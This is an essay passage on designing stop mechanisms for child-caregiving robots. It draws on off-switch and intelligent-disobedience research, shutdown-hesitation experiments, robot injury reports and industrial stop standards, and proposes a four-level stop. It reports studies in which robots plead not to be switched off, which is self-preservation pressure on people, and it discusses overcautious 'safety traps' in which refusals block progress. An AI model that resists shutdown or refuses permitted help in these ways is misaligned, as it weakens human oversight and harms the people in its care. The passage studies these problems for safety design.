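A robot that refuses to act usually leaves the person as they were, while a robot that refuses to stop goes on doing something to them. The standard example of justified disobedience is a guide dog that won't lead its blind handler into traffic. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this with a person who proposes an action and an assistant that obeys or disobeys. The assistant can recognise harmful actions that the person can't, and its best strategy is to block those and allow the rest. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the person can trust such an assistant even though it makes the final decision.

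But in their game, disobedience always leaves the world unchanged, as when the dog stays on the pavement. A robot that disobeys "stop" keeps moving the brush, so their reassuring result doesn't apply to it.

Mistakes also have different consequences. If the robot is wrong about Mohammed's bag, he waits for a nurse, but if it is wrong about the sore gum, the child is in pain until the robot finishes, and she can't fetch someone else or push the arm away.

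The scale of disobedience in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) partly captures this difference. A dog that refuses to cross the road is at level 2, and a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle, briefly taking control, is at level 3. Mirsky regards high-level disobedience as riskier in surgery, education and mental health, where goals are complex and feedback is slow. In several of her examples, machines disobey by stopping, such as a robot vacuum that refuses to keep cleaning when a small animal is in its way. Those examples support letting a robot halt, but not letting it carry on when told to stop.

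The distinction has exceptions in both directions. Refusing to act can do terrible harm, as when a robot won't fetch a diabetic's insulin. Hornig and Mirsky describe "safety traps", in which the assistant keeps preventing harm but the person never makes any progress. A robot that always refused to help an old woman out of her chair because she might fall would keep her safe but confined. The wording of an order also doesn't settle whether the robot should obey it. "Move out of the doorway" asks the robot to act, but a robot that refuses is confining someone. "Let go" is a stop, but a robot holding a child's hand at the kerb should refuse it until the traffic has passed.

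A better test is whether the robot would still be touching, holding or confining the person after it refused. If so, it should give way unless there is an immediate danger of a kind that an adult has named beforehand. Thorstad's definition of the problem leaves room for this, since it asks for robots that shut down on request in specified circumstances. (Some stops are physically dangerous, such as halting halfway through a lift, and the robot then needs a safe way to finish the movement.)

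*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. A caregiving robot should obey almost any instruction to stop but be much more selective about instructions to act. Even the robot in the care-home proposal, which is designed to disobey intelligently, could have an emergency stop on its joystick.

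### Several people with conflicting wishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left "adding a second human" to future work, and nobody seems to have solved the off-switch game for a family that disagrees. The closest theory is about how a robot learns what several people want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that such a robot faces a problem also found in voting, which is that people may gain by misrepresenting their wishes. A girl might exaggerate how much she hates toothbrushing so that her brother has to go first. In a later version, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences clearly if they do enough of the work themselves. This suggests another reason to let a child brush her own front teeth, since she may avoid a spot because it hurts.

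Recent work mostly concerns software agents. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that serving several people differs in kind from serving one, because the agent has to arbitrate between them. *Harness-MU* (2026) arbitrates by weighting each user according to their authority. Suppose the parent's weight is 0.75 and the child's is 0.25. If finishing the brushing is worth +10 to the parent and −20 to the child, the total is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and the robot carries on. This weighting might be a reasonable way to choose a bedtime, but it would let a parent's mild preference outweigh a child's pain.

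*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social skills, includes conflicts between two residents, such as one person picking up the only pair of scissors just as the robot goes to fetch them for another. The robot must name the people affected and propose a resolution, and it fails if it simply carries out one side's request. That approach suits disputes like this one, but when the conflict is about whether to stop, the robot should halt first and discuss it afterwards.

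A second person can also greatly reduce the losses from a child's unreliable stop. Suppose that, for the child who objects mostly to harmless brushing, an adult with perfect judgement checks every stop, finishes the good brushings by hand and abandons the bad ones. If the time and trouble of each stop count as a loss of 1, the evening is worth 8 − 2.4 − 0.76 = 4.84 on average. The 8 is for the good brushings, the 2.4 is for bad brushings that the child lets through, and the 0.76 is for the 76% of evenings on which she says "stop". The robot would get only 2 by ignoring her, so this arrangement is better until the loss from each stop reaches about 4.7, nearly half the value of a good brushing. The adult can be slow to arrive, as long as they do come.

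## Will anyone press the button in time?

A person sitting beside the robot with a hand on the stop button has a good chance of pressing it in time, but most families won't have anyone to do this. The adult may be cooking or at work, and the child, who feels the harm first, may be unable to reach the button or afraid to press it.

Six things have to go right for someone to stop a robot that is causing harm. A person has to notice the harm, judge that the robot is in the wrong, decide to stop it, reach the control, and press it properly. Then the robot has to come to rest. As an illustration, if each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time.

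| Step | The child | A parent in another room | A remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Feels the harm first, but may think it is normal | Has to hear crying over a running tap | Sees only what the cameras show, and the robot's arm may hide the child's face |
| Judge | May assume that the robot knows best | May take the crying for bedtime fuss | Doesn't know how this child usually behaves |
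| Decide | May not want to disobey the parent who said to cooperate | May not want to take over the job | May not want to annoy a customer |
| Reach | May have the robot's arm in the way | Has to climb the stairs or find a phone | Is already at the controls, unless busy with another home |
| Press | Has wet hands, or a mouth full of foam | May have to unlock the phone and open an app | Needs a working connection |
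| Come to rest | Stays stuck if the robot stops without letting go | Can free the child, but has to get there first | Can't free the child by hand |

### Watching with a hand on the button

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, tested people under nearly ideal conditions. Each of 41 adults sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight towards them from 3.5 metres away, at 0.4 metres per second. Their task was to click a mouse when the robot was as close as they could comfortably let it come. They had practised once and had nothing else to do.

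The robot stopped 62 to 66 centimetres away on average when its arms were down, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. It stopped about 98 centimetres away with its arms stretched forward, as a caregiving robot's are for most of its work. But the arms reached 45 centimetres ahead of its body, so people let its hands come roughly 9 to 14 centimetres closer than they let its body come when its arms were down.

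People's limits also varied widely. To stay outside the limits of 80% of people, the robot would have had to stop 88 centimetres away with its arms down and 1.47 metres away with them fully extended. Someone who hesitated for two seconds would have let the robot come 80 centimetres closer, which is more than the average gap people left when its arms were down.

Gao and colleagues ran the test in two rooms, one 5 metres wide and the other 2.5 metres wide. In the narrow room people were less comfortable and their pupils were wider, but they didn't stop the robot detectably sooner. So people may feel more uneasy in a small room without pressing the button any earlier, which is a concern for robots used in bathrooms. No children took part. A robot that brushes a child's teeth also has to come closer than any of these limits, so people can't use its distance to decide when to press.

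*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes people holding stop buttons who had a harder decision to make. Four professional dancers and eight researchers met for five three-day workshops, where the dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms. One dancer guided an arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. A colleague watched each arm and held its emergency stop button.

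In February 2024 one of the dancers was resting between dances, leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off, while the team tested a recorded movement. By mistake, they played a recording from the other arm, which had more open space around it. The operator was already watching with her hand over the button:

- After 12 seconds she shifted her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it sank lower.
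- After 20 seconds the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at her. The colleague running the software made a worried noise and stood up.
- After 27 seconds the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs.
- After 29 seconds it was close to the dancer's left thigh, and she pressed the button. The power cut out, the arm froze with a loud clunk, and she said "sorry".

She pressed the button in time, but people in the room had looked uneasy for about nine seconds before that without saying anything. They had noticed something and were still working out whether it was a problem. A parent who had to come from the kitchen would have arrived too late. The dancer was in much the same position as a person receiving care, not expecting danger and unable to get up easily. The cushions the team had added for safety may have made it harder to escape.

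Afterwards the operator said she had feared she hadn't pressed the button properly. She had also worried about shutting the robot down while a dancer was having a great time. In another dance that day, an arm swung into a dancer's back. The colleague holding the button tensed, with her hand over it, but didn't press because she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. She was right, and the dancer called it one of their nicest moments with the robot.

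The team discussed whether an expert in robotics or an expert in dance should hold the button. In one episode, a robotics expert was more likely to see that the arm was playing the wrong recording. In the other, a dance expert was more likely to see that the dancer had chosen to turn their back on the arm. Similarly, a remote supervisor may know what the robot should do next, while a parent knows whether the child's shriek means pain or fun. Benford and colleagues conclude that the person with the button needs to know both the dancers and the robots. A parent should therefore practise with the robot before it touches the child, and press the button a few times to learn how it feels.

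The arms could also stop by themselves. If a dancer guiding an arm moved it faster or farther than the manufacturer's limits allowed, it locked without warning and ended the dance. The frustrated dancers asked a colleague to explain the limits and wiggled the arms to feel for them, but neither worked well, and they eventually had to move more slowly. This safeguard interrupted dances that were going well, and it did nothing about the wrong recording, which a person had to stop. Frequent freezes might also make people worse at responding to real trouble. A parent whose robot locks up several times a day may get used to restarting it without checking on the child.

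### Trusting the robot too much

The button operators at the workshops were wary of robots they barely knew, but a family that has had a robot for a year will probably watch it less closely. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, call this danger "overtrust". People overtrust a robot when they accept a risk because they believe the robot can do something it can't, or accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it.

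Their example is a patient wearing a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's limbs. Someone has programmed it for twenty repetitions of an exercise, but partway through, the patient shows a fair amount of discomfort. The doctor might stop the session, or might let it continue on the assumption that the machine knows best. Parents could make the same mistake with a therapy robot at home, seeing their child's distress but not pressing the button because they think the robot knows better than they do when to end.

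The best evidence they cite is an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), in which a mobile robot led people to a meeting room, sometimes after a detour into the wrong room. During a staged emergency, people followed the robot even when it had guided them badly. Many said they thought it knew more than they did or couldn't fail. In earlier, virtual versions of the experiment, most people who had seen the robot make a mistake chose not to follow it. People therefore seem more sceptical of a simulated robot than of one in front of them, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which care staff watch videos and say they would step in.

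But following a robot out of a building is very different from letting one hurt a child. The people in the experiment needed a way out and may have had no better guide, whereas a parent in the bathroom can see the child's face. No experiment seems to have tested how long parents let a real robot continue while their own child is upset.

Reliability makes the problem worse, because people stop expecting failures from a machine that seldom fails. After 300 uneventful evenings of toothbrushing, a sensible parent will be downstairs instead of watching. Borenstein and colleagues accept this. A hospital can require a parent to stay in the room during therapy, but nobody can enforce that at home.

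### Reluctance to switch a robot off

Even a person who is watching may hesitate to stop the robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann et al., 2018), 85 adults, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small Nao robot, planning a week and playing a question-and-answer game. A voice over the loudspeaker then told each participant they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded with a scripted plea that began "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

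Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea to stay on, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched the robot off waited 10.0 seconds on average if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they hadn't. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they were curious or afraid of doing something wrong.

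The robot had chatted and joked with some participants and been strictly businesslike with others. Its manner made no clear difference to how many people switched it off. After a plea, people hesitated longer with the businesslike robot (14.4 seconds) than with the friendly one (6.2 seconds), perhaps because they hadn't expected it to plead. A manufacturer therefore can't solve the problem just by making the robot less friendly.

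In an earlier experiment, people hesitated to switch off a robot, but none refused. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with a cat's face, and then told them to switch it off with a dial. The robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. They believed that switching it off would erase its memory and personality for good. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, taking 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. These averages are rough because each group had only 8 to 11 people.

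Nobody refused to switch the robot off in the study by Bartneck and colleagues, perhaps because the researchers told them to do it, whereas Horstmann and colleagues gave people a choice. If so, a child may be more likely to press the button when a parent says "press this whenever you don't like it" than when the parent only points it out.

Nobody was in danger in either experiment. An adult who sees a robot crushing a child's hand is very unlikely to be swayed by the robot's pleas. But a moral e-stop is mostly for milder cases, such as a child who is unhappy about a hair wash, where a plea could easily dissuade someone from stopping the robot. Neither experiment included children, who tend to see robots as more human than adults do and so may find it harder to switch off one that pleads. The obvious remedy is for the robot to say nothing when someone presses the button.

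How the robot stops may affect whether a child is willing to stop it again. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robot arm and then switched it off. When all the motors cut out at once, most students described the arm as if it had died. When it folded up slowly first, most said it had gone to sleep. A small child who thinks she has killed the robot might not press the button again, though nobody has tested this. But a slow fold keeps the arm moving after the press, which is a problem if the robot is hurting her with a brush. The robot could instead stop immediately and fold up later.

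People had trouble with the button itself in Horstmann's experiment. A short press made the robot give a status report, and people had to hold the button down to switch it off. The participants were young adults in a quiet room, and the researchers had explained the button beforehand. Even so, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt, and eight of them needed between four and seven. Eleven people needed help from the experimenter.

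### When the robot is the only way to reach an adult

A child who can't stop the robot can still fetch someone. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira tested how 59 Portuguese children aged eight to ten would try to do this. Each child sat alone with a small talking robot called Simon, which a researcher secretly controlled. After a few tasks, Simon told the child to ask it to call the researcher back. When the child asked, Simon answered "Sorry I do not understand" three times before it agreed.

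At first most children tried again, repeating the request, simplifying it, speaking more slowly or adding "please". By the third failure they were mostly frustrated and took longer to respond. More of them had stopped talking to Simon or were looking around for the researcher, and a few stood up or left the room. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment mostly tried to solve the problem themselves, and those who gave up typically did so after the third failure.

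Parreira considers the children's response competent, since they wanted a researcher and the robot was only a means of getting one. That seems right, but their response worked because an adult was nearby. When the parent is at work, a child has nobody to look for. The approved way to reach an adult also depended on the machine that had failed, a weakness a home robot could easily share. If a robot uses the same microphone and software to hear "stop" and "call Mum", both commands are likely to fail together.

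The children also made allowances for the robot. Their ratings of how much they liked and trusted it were no lower afterwards. Earlier, Simon had interrupted some of them while they were answering a question, and 21 of the 25 children in that part of the analysis moved on to its next question. Together with children's tendency to go along with robots, this suggests that a child may adapt to a robot's bad behaviour instead of objecting to it. But Simon only talked, and a child in pain would probably be less forgiving.

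### Children whom robots have hurt

The best-known case happened at the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022. A robot arm had just taken one of a seven-year-old boy's pieces when he quickly moved another piece onto the same square. As The Washington Times (2022) describes the video, the arm reached for the new piece and gripped the boy's finger instead. Four adults rushed in and struggled to free him, according to AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022). Freeing him took about 15 seconds, and his finger was broken.

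The adults saw at once that something was wrong and reached the boy quickly, but they had no fast way to make the gripper let go. An ordinary emergency stop might not have helped, because an arm that freezes can keep its grip. Style Magazine's *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* reports that the chess federation had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident, and that the federation's president said the operators would have to think about strengthening protection.

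Humanoid robots have recently injured children at public shows. In 2026, a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, leaned in close to a Unitree G1 during a martial-arts display, and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, adds that in March another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi Province by swinging its arm during a dance.

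It isn't clear who was controlling the robot in Xinjiang. The boy's parents said that staff were operating it and offered no help afterwards, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet and seems to be the only source for this claim. If it is true, having a person at the controls was not enough to protect the boy. According to a subheading in Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot worked "as intended", but the article gives no source for this. The statement is still plausible, because the robot was there to perform kicks and the boy was standing where one landed.

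None of these robots was looking after a child, and news reports can't show how often such injuries happen. But the reports do show how little time there can be to stop a robot. The adults in Moscow had seconds to act, and in Xinjiang the kick was over before anyone could have pressed a button.

### What would a better button change?

A better button would mostly help with the last three steps. It could be placed where the child can reach it, work at the first touch and make the robot let go as well as stop. Much of the trouble people had with Horstmann's robot would disappear if one short press switched it off. A click or a light could show an operator that her press had worked. People would also have one less reason to hesitate if the robot stayed silent.

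A perfect button wouldn't improve the first three steps, because it can't help a parent hear crying from downstairs or help a supervisor know whether this child always screams at bath time. In the example with six steps that each work nine times in ten, perfecting the last three would raise the chance of a timely stop from 53% to 73%. Keeping the ordinary button but adding a second person who could press it would raise the chance to 75%, and doing both would raise it to 93%. That last figure is optimistic because it assumes the two people fail independently. In practice, each may leave the watching to the other, and both may trust the robot too much.

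Borenstein and colleagues suggest several ways to keep adults attentive. The robot could work only while a caregiver is nearby, or only if someone presses a button at intervals. The second idea is attractive because the robot would stop when nobody was paying attention, whereas an ordinary robot would carry on. But if a parent has to press a button every minute while the robot brushes a child's teeth, the robot saves them little effort, and they will soon press the button without looking up.

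One option is to have the robot fail on purpose now and then, since early research on automation found that occasional mistakes kept people alert. The timing would matter, because an exoskeleton that refuses to start up a ladder only annoys the child wearing it, but one that fails halfway up will almost certainly cause an injury. Parents who know that some faults are deliberate may also ignore a real one.

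The only protection against harm as fast as the kick in Xinjiang is to use a robot that is too slow or too weak to cause it, or one that keeps its distance from the child.

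## How could the mechanism be built?

A caregiving robot needs two kinds of stop. One ends whatever the robot is doing to the child and leaves her somewhere safe, and the other cuts the power if the robot malfunctions. Factory engineers have long experience with both, but they design many factory stops on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless, which isn't true of a robot holding a child.

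### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in what happens to the power to the motors, as JVL, a Danish motor manufacturer, explains in a product manual. The last column of the table applies them to a robot with a toothbrush in a child's mouth.

| Category | What happens to the power | What happens to the toothbrush |
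|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can | The arm sags or its brakes lock, and the brush may stay in her mouth |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm can draw the brush out before it loses power |
| 2 | It stays on | The arm can draw the brush out, hold still and move again later |

The manufacturer chooses among these categories after assessing the risks, and one machine can have all three. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains the same categories under a US standard and recommends category 1 for emergencies.

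A second standard, ISO 13850 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deals with emergency stops in particular. Three of its rules matter here:

- The emergency stop works at all times and overrides every other function. A robot couldn't finish the back teeth first, and a parent couldn't tell it to ignore the button for two minutes.
- The stop lasts until someone resets the control by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine, so someone has to do that separately.
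- The stop must be category 0 or 1, so the motors end up without power.

The first two rules suit a moral e-stop, and the second prohibits a robot from starting to brush again by itself after ten seconds. The third is a problem because a robot may need its motors to keep supporting a child after it stops. Most moral e-stops should therefore be category 2 stops that follow the first two rules, with a true emergency stop as a backup.

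### How cutting the power can hurt a child

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines such machines partly as ones that "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a stiff robot 1.5 metres tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.5) = 6.6 metres per second, or about 24 kilometres an hour. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and slow the fall, but it could still land on a small child.

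*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September. Its sensors watch for people, and depending on what the sensors detect, the robot moves out of the way, stands still or drops to its knees. A kneeling robot doesn't have far to fall, so this would be a good position for cutting the power. But a caregiving robot would need a different trigger, because Digit 5 reacts when people come close, and a robot that washes children is close to them all the time. It would also have to check that no child was underneath it before it knelt. A wide, heavy base on wheels would avoid most of these difficulties.

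Hands also pose a problem when the power is cut. If only a motor keeps the fingers closed, they go slack and drop what they hold. If a brake or screw mechanism keeps them closed, they stay shut and would not release a trapped finger like that of the boy at the chess tournament in Moscow. Because neither design suits both cases, an arm that carries children should lock when it loses power and have a lever that an adult can pull to open it, while a hand that only holds a toothbrush can go slack.

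In the bath, the danger comes from the water. If a robot shuts down while holding up a baby, it leaves the baby in the bath and also switches off the camera and phone line it could have used to get help.

Factories have a milder version of this problem. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that a robot can't always abandon a physical action halfway without creating new risks. He distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, because a robot can be working safely but no longer have permission to continue. A child who says "stop" during a gentle hair wash has withdrawn permission in this sense. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers decide in advance how the machine should break off each action, and have someone approve the plan.

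### What counts as a safe state?

The safe state for a caregiving robot depends on the kind of care it is giving. A stop has to end some of the robot's actions at once and let others continue until the child is safe.

| Care | What stops at once | What continues | When the stop is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding or lifting | Raising, carrying or squeezing the child | Supporting her weight while lowering her | She is resting on a bed, a chair or the floor, and the robot's arms are open |
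| Bathing | Scrubbing and running water | Supporting a child who can't sit up alone, watching her and calling an adult | She is out of the water, or an adult has taken over |
| Feeding | Bringing more food | Drawing the spoon straight back and watching for choking | Her mouth is empty and the spoon is out of reach of her face |
| Talking | Speech, music and any recording for the company | Listening for a call for help | The robot is silent |

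When a child in the bath shouts "stop", she probably wants the robot to stop scrubbing her, not to stop keeping her head above water. The robot's software therefore has to treat washing her and guarding her as separate jobs.

A robot can't always let go of a child as soon as she tells it to stop. Lowering her 80 centimetres at 20 centimetres per second, for example, takes four seconds. Lowering her faster would end the hold sooner but might frighten her more. The robot should stop lifting immediately and turn on a light so that she knows it has registered her objection.

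A robot should begin a task only if it could stop safely at any point, and for some tasks that means first checking that an adult is in the house. A robot bathing a baby, for example, can't just let go, and lifting out a wet, struggling baby has its own risks. Unless an adult can come, the robot has no safe way to stop, so it shouldn't start the bath.

### A stop with four levels

The design below combines the engineers' stop categories, the paediatric rules on dissent, and the experiments on how people use off switches. No manufacturer has built it, and nobody has tested it with children.

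| Level | Who can trigger it | What the robot does | Who may restart it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause and ask | Anyone in the room, or the robot's distress detector | Stops moving, takes any tool off the child's body and asks her what is wrong | The child, by a clear yes | The time and the task |
| 2. Withdraw and release | The child, a parent or a remote operator | Lets go, moves back and ends the task, unless the child agrees to one more try | The child for that one try, and after that a parent, if the child is willing | Which control worked, and how long the robot took to let go |
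| 3. Make safe and call an adult | The same people, or the robot itself, when letting go would be dangerous or the child needs help | Completes the exit for that kind of care, stays with the child and calls adults in an agreed order | An adult who is with the child | Whom it called and when they answered |
| 4. Cut the power | Anyone who presses the red button, or the robot's safety circuit if a lower level fails | Gets into a stable position if it can, then locks its joints and shuts off the motors | An adult who has checked the robot, or a technician if the cause is unclear | Sensor readings from the minute before the cut |

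The child doesn't need to know about the levels. She says "stop", pushes the arm or presses her button, and the robot does whatever will end the contact safely. It goes silent during a story, uses level 2 during toothbrushing and uses level 3 during a lift. Only the red button always triggers level 4, and a robot that is carrying someone at that point still needs brakes that hold without power.

A child can halt the robot at any time, but her halt has to wait if there is an immediate danger that an adult has named beforehand, such as traffic. She can't command the robot. Her "yes" lets it finish something that a parent has already allowed, but not start something new, such as lifting her brother onto the worktop.

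A parent can restart the robot after a stop at any of the first three levels, but after a level 3 stop, only if an adult is with the child. Restarting makes the task available again but doesn't override the child. If a mother at work taps "resume" and her son keeps his mouth shut, the robot doesn't put the toothbrush in.

The exception is a safeguarding alert, which is a report that someone may be using the robot to hurt the child. The alert should come from a person, such as a helpline worker the child has spoken to, because a detector would flag too many innocent parents. After an alert, the parent can't restart any function that touches or confines the child until someone trained in child protection agrees. This lock could endanger the child, because a violent father whose robot won't restart may guess that his daughter has told someone. So the helpline worker should decide whether to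 lock the robot at once or wait until the child is safe.

Keeping records involves a similar trade-off. Gill-Lakhowal wants factories to document who approved each exit, who had authority at every point and how fast a withdrawal reaches the motors. A maker of caregiving robots needs the same information to find faults. But a list of refusals could endanger a child in a violent home, so the parent's app should show only unfinished tasks. The other records could stay encrypted on the robot for, say, a month and then be deleted unless someone is investigating an injury.

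A plain off switch would be easier to build and test than a stop with four levels, and one objection is that four levels are too many and the switch would be more reliable. But the switch does the same thing whether the robot is telling a story or carrying a baby downstairs, and that is the wrong thing to do when it is carrying a baby. The levels make the machine more complex so that the child has less to think about.

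### Back in the bathroom

Suppose the robot is brushing the four-year-old's teeth and the brush hits her sore gum. She says "stop" through a mouthful of foam, the speech software doesn't recognise it, and she pushes the robot's arm. A force sensor registers the push and triggers level 2.

How far the brush still travels depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* before braking begins and the braking rate *a*:

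stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

If the brush is moving at 10 centimetres per second, the delay is a tenth of a second and the arm brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the brush travels another 1.5 centimetres before it stops. If the signal had to go to a remote operator's computer and back, taking half a second, the brush would travel 5.5 centimetres, which could be far enough to reach the throat in a small mouth. The sensor and the brake should therefore both be in the robot.

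The arm then pulls the brush out the way it went in, and the robot finds out what hurts. If she agrees to one more try, the robot brushes only the other side of her mouth. If she pushes again, it stops brushing for the night.

The other members of the family can affect the outcome as well:

- If her seven-year-old brother shouts "stop" from the door, the robot goes to level 1 and asks her whether she wants to go on.
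- If the parent presses "stop" at work, the robot goes to level 2, and the girl can't restart it by saying yes.
- If the brother hits the red button, the power goes off. The hand goes slack, so she can take the brush out herself, but the arm stays where it was until an adult comes. Here the power cut is worse than level 2, though not dangerous.

The design does little for a girl who keeps quiet because her father told her to cooperate.

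### Controls that a small child can reach

PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, is an example of what to avoid because its power switch is hidden near its tail, where they are unlikely to find it. Hiding the switch presumably makes the seal more lifelike and harder to turn off by accident, but it also leaves the staff to decide when to turn it off.

For PARO this may be acceptable. The seal is small enough to push away, and the evidence reviewed in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* suggests that it reduces agitation and improves mood when trained staff run structured sessions. During these sessions, a staff member is usually there to take it away. Designers can't rely on either safeguard for a robot that lifts or washes people. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* notes that robots may make older people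 less dependent on others but more dependent on technology, and being unable to find the off switch makes that dependence worse.

An average four-year-old is only about a metre tall, and lower still when she is in the bath, so she would struggle to reach a button on a humanoid's chest or back. She can nearly always reach the part of the robot that is touching her, so the best stop control is probably the arm itself. Engineers could cover it with a soft skin that registers a push, a slap or a squeeze. Fixed buttons beside the bath and the bed would add a second way to stop the robot.

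| Control | Where it works best | How it can fail | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the arm | Washing, brushing and lifting | Her arms are pinned, or she is too weak to push | Set a low force threshold and accept false alarms |
| Fixed button | Places where the robot always gives the same care | It is out of reach or her hands are full | Put it at her height and test it with her sitting down |
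| Spoken "stop" | Stories, games and lessons | Foam, running water or unclear speech | Accept many words, and never rely on speech alone |
| Raised hand | Toothbrushing and feeding | The robot's arm blocks its camera | Use a second camera that the arm can't block |
| Wristband | Playing around the house | It is flat, lost or on someone else's wrist | Check it before starting any care |
| Remote operator | A child who can't use the other controls | Delay, a lost connection or an operator watching another home | Train the operator and limit how many homes one person watches |

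Factory practice helps with some details. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, describes a red control on a yellow background, with precautions against accidental pressing. The standard also allows pull cords, which a toddler could easily reach from the floor, but a cord that long could also go round her neck. Designers should not copy the hinged covers that prevent accidental presses in factories, because a small child may not manage the cover and a mistaken halt delays a family by only a few seconds.

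Remote operators need practice too. Therapists and teachers already use remote-controlled robots with children. For *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) interviewed some of them and tested the controls with beginners, who found remote operation confusing and slow to learn. Mott still recommends keeping the robots' autonomy low, because a person can adapt when something unexpected happens in a session. Those operators mostly choose what a robot says, but an operator who may have to stop a moving arm has less time to find the right button.

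Several controls together can be much better than one. Suppose that during toothbrushing a spoken "stop" works 60% of the time, a push works 90% of the time, and the wall button works 50% of the time because the child often can't reach it. If she tries all three and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2%. But if the robot's arm has pinned hers, the push and the button both fail, and the chance that she can't stop the robot rises to 40%. Designers should therefore care more about whether the controls fail for different reasons than about how many there are.

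Siblings will play with all of these stops. A boy who discovers that his sister's robot freezes when he shouts will shout again, especially if it freezes in a funny position. The robot should still pause every time, since one day he may be right, but it can make the game dull by always pausing in the same quiet way. If she depends on the robot to eat, though, thirty pauses in one meal harm her, and an adult has to deal with her brother. Restarting the robot after level 2 should require a parent's code or key, so that no child can set it going on another child.

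### Keeping the stop separate from the main software

The robot's main software talks to the child, recognises objects and plans movements. It is too complicated for anyone to test completely, so the stop should run on a separate safety controller, a small computer with its own battery and sensors, wired directly to the brakes and motors. It could work in four steps:

1. A push or a button press goes straight to the safety controller, without passing through the main software.
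2. The controller blocks any new movement command from the main software.
3. It runs the exit that engineers have prepared for that moment, such as drawing the brush out.
4. If the robot hasn't reached its safe state within a few seconds, the controller applies the brakes and cuts the power.

The third step is the difficult one, because the controller has to know whether the robot is holding a child to choose the right exit. If the main software supplies this information, the controller is no longer independent of that software. Weight sensors in the arms could supply the information instead. Recognising a spoken "stop" also takes fairly complex software, which is another reason for the controller to accept a push or a press without waiting for confirmation from the speech system.

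Designers can make some failures trigger the stop. In many factory emergency stops, a small current flows through the button all the time and a press interrupts it, so a broken wire has the same effect as a press. Similarly, a wireless wristband can send a signal ten times a second. If the robot receives nothing for half a second, it acts as if the child had pressed stop.

A lost internet connection needs a different response, because the controls on the robot still work and only people outside the house can no longer stop it. A robot that is telling a story can carry on. If it is washing or lifting a child and the only adult who can stop it is a remote operator, it should complete its exit and let go. It shouldn't start intimate care again until the connection has been stable for a while. This will annoy families with poor Wi-Fi, but otherwise the robot would be handling a child when no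 adult could intervene.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing a system by withdrawing its authority at random moments and comparing its behavior with the approved exit. For a caregiving robot, engineers would do this with a weighted doll. If stopping is dangerous for only two seconds of a two-minute bath, such as during the transfer over the edge of the tub, each random test has a 1 in 60 chance of hitting that moment. Engineers would need about 180 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, since (59/60)^179 is just under 0.05. It therefore makes sense to test the transfers separately and far more often. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the tests after any update to the safety controller.

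### What a halt does to the child

A stop that is physically safe may still upset the child who used it. In the screw-sorting experiment, 20 students saw the arm's motors cut out at once, and another 20 saw the arm fold up slowly first. In the first group, 17 students described the arm in negative terms such as "dying", compared with 3 in the second. Eighteen students in the first group said the arm should move differently, and many of their suggestions resembled the slow fold, which they had never seen. Oberlender and Erel conclude that designers should plan how a robot shuts down as carefully as the rest of its behaviour.

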